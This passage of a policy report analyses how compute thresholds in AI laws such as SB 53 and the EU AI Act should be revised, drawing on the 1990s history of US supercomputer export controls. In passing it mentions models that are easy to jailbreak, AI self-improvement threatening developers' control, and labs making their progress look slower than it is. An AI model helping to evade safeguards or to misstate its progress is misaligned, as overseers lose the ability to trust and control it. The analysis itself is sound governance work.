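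### One starting figure, two directions

The growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency determine how fast a compute threshold goes out of date. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year, but its data end in 2023.

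As an illustration, let efficiency improve 3-fold and the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold every year. A legislature that wants its line to mark a constant level of capability must divide the figure by 3 each year. One that wants to keep catching the same small number of leading models must multiply it by 4.5. After t years:

constant-capability line = 10^26 ÷ 3^t

leading-models line = 10^26 × 4.5^t

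| Years after enactment | Line for constant capability | Line for the leading models | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 182 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^27 | 2,460 |

Whether a revision should raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on the threshold's purpose. Leaving it at 10^26 is wrong for both purposes, because after two years the law misses models as capable as the ones it was written to cover, and it covers models trained with only a twentieth of the compute of the largest.

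Moderate errors in the rates change the figures but not the directions. After two years, the constant-capability line is 2.5 × 10^25 if efficiency only doubles each year and 4 × 10^24 if it improves 5-fold each year. At the 3-fold rate, a tenfold difference in compute equals about 25 months of efficiency gains. A model at the EU's 10^25 line in February 2028 would therefore be about as capable as one at California's 10^26 line when SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

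The growth rate may already be too high. The largest known model in October 2023 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and the usual figure for leading models in late 2026 is 10^27. At that rate of growth, about 3.6-fold a year, the leading-models line would reach 1.3 × 10^27 after two years instead of 2 × 10^27. This is only a rough check, because both compute figures are outsiders' estimates.

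A threshold based on danger might not have to fall as fast as one based on capability. Erben and colleagues note that a risky model may become less dangerous as people build defences, sometimes with the help of other AI models. Suppose these defences raise the level of capability that counts as dangerous, measured in the compute it originally took to reach, by 50% each year. The threshold would then have to halve each year instead of falling to a third, going from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25 after two years. If society adapted exactly as fast as efficiency improved, 10^26 would stay right indefinitely. A legislator who is worried about danger and wants to keep the figure fixed has to assume roughly that rate of adaptation, which nobody has measured.

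Erben and colleagues expected the EU's threshold to rise regularly, because in 2025 compute still seemed to be growing faster than efficiency. They warned that the plan would fail if efficiency began to grow faster than compute, or if developers stopped training bigger models and instead improved existing ones through post-training that uses little compute. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations suggests that one of these changes may have begun, at least at one leading company. A threshold of 2 × 10^27 would not cover any of those models.

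### Export limits on computers

The US government faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it required a licence to export powerful computers to certain countries and measured their power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit applied to a machine's speed rather than a total number of operations, but it went out of date in the same way. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the limits repeatedly, and the figures below come from its reports.

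| Date | Licence threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Before January 1996 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| December 2000 | 28,000 |
| Before the January 2002 change | 85,000 |
| After the January 2002 change | 190,000 |

The last figure is 95 times the one from January 1996, an average increase of about 2.1-fold a year. The comparison is rough because the government also sorted countries into four tiers in 1996, as GAO's *Export Controls* explains, and the later figures apply to countries such as China, India and Russia. Even a threshold of 190,000 MTOPS would be far too low today. One Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 5,000 times as many operations per second, ignoring differences in how the two measures count operations.

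After the threshold changed in 1996, computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, according to GAO. Exporters took over much of the government's work of checking who was buying and for what purpose. They had to keep records of every buyer of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS, but the government received incomplete information. A legislature that raises an AI threshold and relies on companies' own records for everything below it could have the same problem.

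The National Defense Authorization Act of 1998, enacted in November 1997, requires the President to send Congress a report justifying any change to the threshold. The executive branch issued such a report in July 1999, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) examined whether it met the law's requirements. GAO recommended that the government clarify the criteria it used to set the figures. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for export to China, Russia and other sensitive countries, only 141 of which required a licence.

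The reports did not get much better. In late 2001 the Bush administration justified the increase to 190,000 partly by predicting that machines with 32 Intel Itanium processors would flood the market early the next year, according to the trade publication IT World Canada. The administration also argued that other countries would sell such computers if the United States did not. GAO concluded that the increase was "not adequately justified" and called for more thorough analysis in the full title of *Export Controls* (2002). GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that another report still did not fully address the 1998 act's requirements.

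The duty to give reasons let auditors and Congress see how weak the reasons were, but it had little effect on the threshold, which went up anyway. A drafter who wants reasons to matter has to attach a consequence to weak ones, such as delaying the change until an auditor is satisfied.

A bigger problem was that the government kept raising a threshold based on a measure that no longer worked. In December 2000, GAO called the system ineffective because a country could link many uncontrolled computers together. Such clusters had reached 70,000 MTOPS when the licence threshold was 28,000. GAO also considered MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure. The government apparently took several years to replace it with weighted teraflops, which adjust for the type of processor. In the meantime, it raised the threshold from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS.

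Distillation and extra computation at run time make training compute a less reliable measure of capability, roughly as clustering made MTOPS a less reliable measure of computing power. An agency that can change only a threshold's value will keep changing it. This history strengthens the case for Bommasani and colleagues' advice to provide for replacing the metric.

Officials raised the export limits on computers largely because the computers had become too common to control, whether or not they had become less useful to a foreign army. That makes sense for an export licence, which achieves nothing if the buyer can get a similar computer elsewhere. But wide availability is a poor reason to exempt an AI model from incident reporting, because a regulator can still learn from an incident involving a common model.

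### Five ways to change the figure

Legislators can choose among several methods of revision, or combine them.

| Method | Who decides each change | How quickly the line can move | How far ahead developers know the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in the statute | Nobody, after enactment | Continuously | Years |
| Fraction of the largest known run | In effect, the company with the largest run | As soon as a larger run becomes known | Hardly at all |
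| Scheduled review, then a vote | The legislature | A year or more | Months, while a bill is pending |
| Power delegated to an agency | The agency | Months | As long as the statute or agency allows |
| Expiry date | The legislature | At each expiry | Until the next expiry |

A formula is the most predictable way to update the threshold. If the statute divided the threshold by 3 every January, a developer could calculate the 2029 figure today, and lobbyists would have no annual decision to influence. Governments adjust tax brackets in a similar way, using an official measure of inflation, but AI has no equivalent measure. Erben and colleagues describe experiments on efficiency at frontier scale as prohibitively expensive, and note that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, which a smooth formula can't follow. Errors in the rate also compound. If the statute assumes a 3-fold improvement each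 year and the true figure is 2-fold, after four years the threshold is about a fifth of what it should be.

Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run avoids the need to measure efficiency by ignoring it. This suits a law about leading companies but is useless for tracking a fixed danger. Erben and colleagues also expect it to make planning difficult and to tempt laboratories to disclose information strategically. If the largest known run is 10^27 operations and a company announces one of 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26. Every model between the two thresholds, which may include several of the company's own, then drops out of the law without having become any safer.

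A more stable version would use the median of the five largest runs, which a single announcement usually can't change much. If the other four runs were all 10^27, the median would stay at 10^27 and the threshold at 10^26. The regulator would still need reliable figures for all five runs, and several leading companies don't publish theirs.

### California's annual review

SB 53 leaves updates to the legislature but requires a yearly review. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider early notice, simplicity and outside verification, as well as input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government, and similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. If a federal law adopts a definition,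 the department must align with it as far as the act's purposes allow.

None of these criteria concerns how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, although the department must also assess evidence relevant to the act's purposes. The Carnegie Endowment gave an example of such evidence in October 2025, noting that DeepSeek's latest models were below 10^26 even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or to persuade to ignore their safeguards than similar American models.

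The department's main instruction is to keep the definition of a frontier model matched to the models at the frontier. With the largest training runs at about 10^27 operations, that would normally mean raising the threshold. But to include the frontier models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26, the department would have to recommend lowering it, which would also bring in many models well behind the frontier. If compute no longer separates leading models from the rest, no compute threshold can satisfy the instruction. Under the statute, the department considers "whether and how" to update the definitions, so it could recommend a different measure.

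The delays before and after an annual review matter as much as the interval between reviews. The department stopped accepting public input on June 1, 2026, seven months before its report is due. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year, it nearly halves in that time. If legislators pass a change in 2027 and it takes effect in January 2028, that compute requirement will have fallen by a factor of 5.7 since public input closed.

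Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year for the EU. Even then, a regulator that wants to keep covering the same few models must set each threshold high enough to allow for the largest training runs doubling in size over the next six months. That requires a forecast, and the forecasts are poor. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

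California legislators have proposed a bill to change the state's AI rules before the first review. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill, the Assure Act, would extend the rules to more companies. A legislative vote gives the change democratic authority, but any bill that reopens a definition also lets companies bargain over the rest of it. Each annual recommendation could restart the kind of negotiation that raised SB 53's revenue threshold in 2025.

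### Letting an agency change the number

An agency can update a threshold without waiting for a bill. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts SB 53, which requires only reassessment, with Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission amend the thresholds by delegated act. A delegated act is a regulation that the Commission adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the Council of the EU can block. Article 51(3) mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons for a change.

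The Commission has nevertheless left its threshold at 10^25. Its outside experts wanted a higher one, but efficiency improvements are a reason to lower it, so leaving it unchanged may have been easiest. Because an agency that can act quickly may still not act, a drafter could require the equivalent agency to publish a decision on a fixed date, even if it decides to change nothing.

In 2025, by contrast, California's legislators removed the Attorney General's proposed power to adjust which developers SB 53 covered. They kept control of a decision that affects large companies, but every correction now requires a new statute. A year later the Governor released recommendations that would give the state considerably more discretion, including power to limit AI systems that design their own successors.

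A federal agency would face more legal obstacles. The Constitution limits how far Congress can delegate its lawmaking power, so Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow (Van Arsdale and Frazier 2024, *Defining "Frontier AI"*). Courts have applied this test leniently, but some commentators expect the Supreme Court to tighten it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also points to the end of Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If Congress told an agency only to regulate "frontier models", a judge could now choose a different reading of the term from the agency's.

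Congress could reduce both risks by specifying whether the threshold is meant to follow the leading models or a level of danger, listing the evidence the agency must use, and allowing it to move the threshold only between, say, 10^25 and 10^27. The range would also reassure legislators who worry about giving an agency too much power. But at the illustrative rates, a threshold that started at 10^26 would reach either end of the range in a little over two years, or sooner if it followed the largest training runs, so Congress would have to return to the subject fairly soon.

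Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan doubt that an agency could keep such criteria up to date, and in their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment they argue partly on this basis for regulating large developers instead of models. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that any threshold will become obsolete but still prefers compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. It wants lawmakers to make quick, regular and easy updating a core part of the design. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would still need some revision, because a threshold of $1 billion in research spending would also catch more companies as the industry grew, though it would probably need changing less often than a compute figure.

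### When the old figure expires

If a threshold expires after two years, legislators have to vote on a new one instead of quietly leaving an outdated figure in force. But if they fail to agree, a law that applies only to models above the threshold would apply to nothing, so opponents could defeat the law by delaying the vote. Relying on expiry dates would be risky in Congress, which has struggled to pass any threshold for frontier AI.

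The statute can avoid the gap by naming a fallback figure. Like the original figure, the fallback has to suit the threshold's legal effect. For a reporting duty, the threshold might drop from 10^26 to 10^25 unless the legislature votes otherwise. Companies that wanted a higher figure would then have a reason to bring evidence, since delay would no longer help them. The same default would be reckless for a licence, because dozens of harmless models could suddenly need permission if the legislature deadlocked.

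Lobbying is likely to favour higher thresholds under any method that requires a decision. A company knows what an exemption would save it, while the people a lower threshold might protect don't know they would benefit. Every change to the computer export thresholds in GAO's figures was an increase. Many of those increases were probably necessary, so the pattern doesn't prove that exporters had too much influence. But it does suggest that a drafter who expects a threshold to fall should not leave each reduction to a separate political fight. With a formula or a low default, the threshold falls unless someone acts to stop it.

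### Models already in training

Training a large model usually takes two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues. If the threshold falls during that time, a developer could become subject to duties it had no reason to prepare for, such as securing the model during training. The simplest protection is to apply the threshold in force when the main training run begins. Regulators can also publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, as Erben and colleagues suggest.

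Lowering the threshold also creates a problem for old models. Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2026, when the threshold was 10^26. Two years later the threshold is 1.1 × 10^25, so the old model is above it, even though it is no more capable than before. The reduction was aimed at new models that get more from the same compute. Using the threshold from the year training began solves this problem too, but a developer that substantially retrains an old model with newer methods should have to use the current threshold.

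Erben and colleagues would rather not lower the threshold when a capability spreads to smaller models. They would use other tools first, because a lower threshold could cover many models that need no attention. This is reasonable for the EU, where the Commission can designate individual models, but a state without that power may have to lower its threshold to reach a small, dangerous model.

A government that revises its threshold quickly can also undo the benefit of a shared figure, such as the states' 10^26. The Center for Data Innovation expects legal definitions of frontier models to diverge further and wants Congress to address this. SB 53's instruction to follow federal definitions would help only if Congress adopted one.

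### Caps that would change every quarter

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill introduced in California on December 7, 2026, would allow much faster changes. State senator Josh Becker wrote it, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is one of its sponsors. It would limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), companies could devote only a limited share of their computing power to this work and would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

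The outlet's report the next day, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes a more conditional power. The office could impose limits only after findings that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. Companies would get less notice under this version, because they might have no cap to plan around until the state decided that the situation was dangerous. Under the first description, they would always have one.

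A share of computing power is a ratio, like the efficiency gap, so 20 percent has the same arithmetic meaning every year, but the amount of self-improvement it allows can change. If a laboratory's total compute grows 4.5-fold in a year, as fast as the largest training runs in the earlier illustration, a constant 20 percent cap would allow 4.5 times as much computation for self-improvement, even before any gain in efficiency. To hold that amount of computation steady, the office would have to cut the cap to 13.7 percent after one quarter and 4.4 percent after four. Quarterly adjustment is therefore not excessive if the aim is to limit the amount of self-improvement, but the cap would change twice during a six-month project.

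Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but didn't name them. Limiting the law to five companies keeps its scope from growing with the industry. But the company ranked sixth can't be sure it will stay exempt, and it may be almost as dangerous as the fifth. A laboratory could leave the list by slowing down, which is what the bill's supporters want, or by making its progress look slower than it is.

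Someone would also have to measure speed. METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only within a wide range, even after weeks inside the company. Errors that large could make the fifth and sixth laboratories swap places from one quarter to the next. The state could name the covered companies once a year and adjust only their caps each quarter, so that a laboratory would at least know whether the law applied to it.
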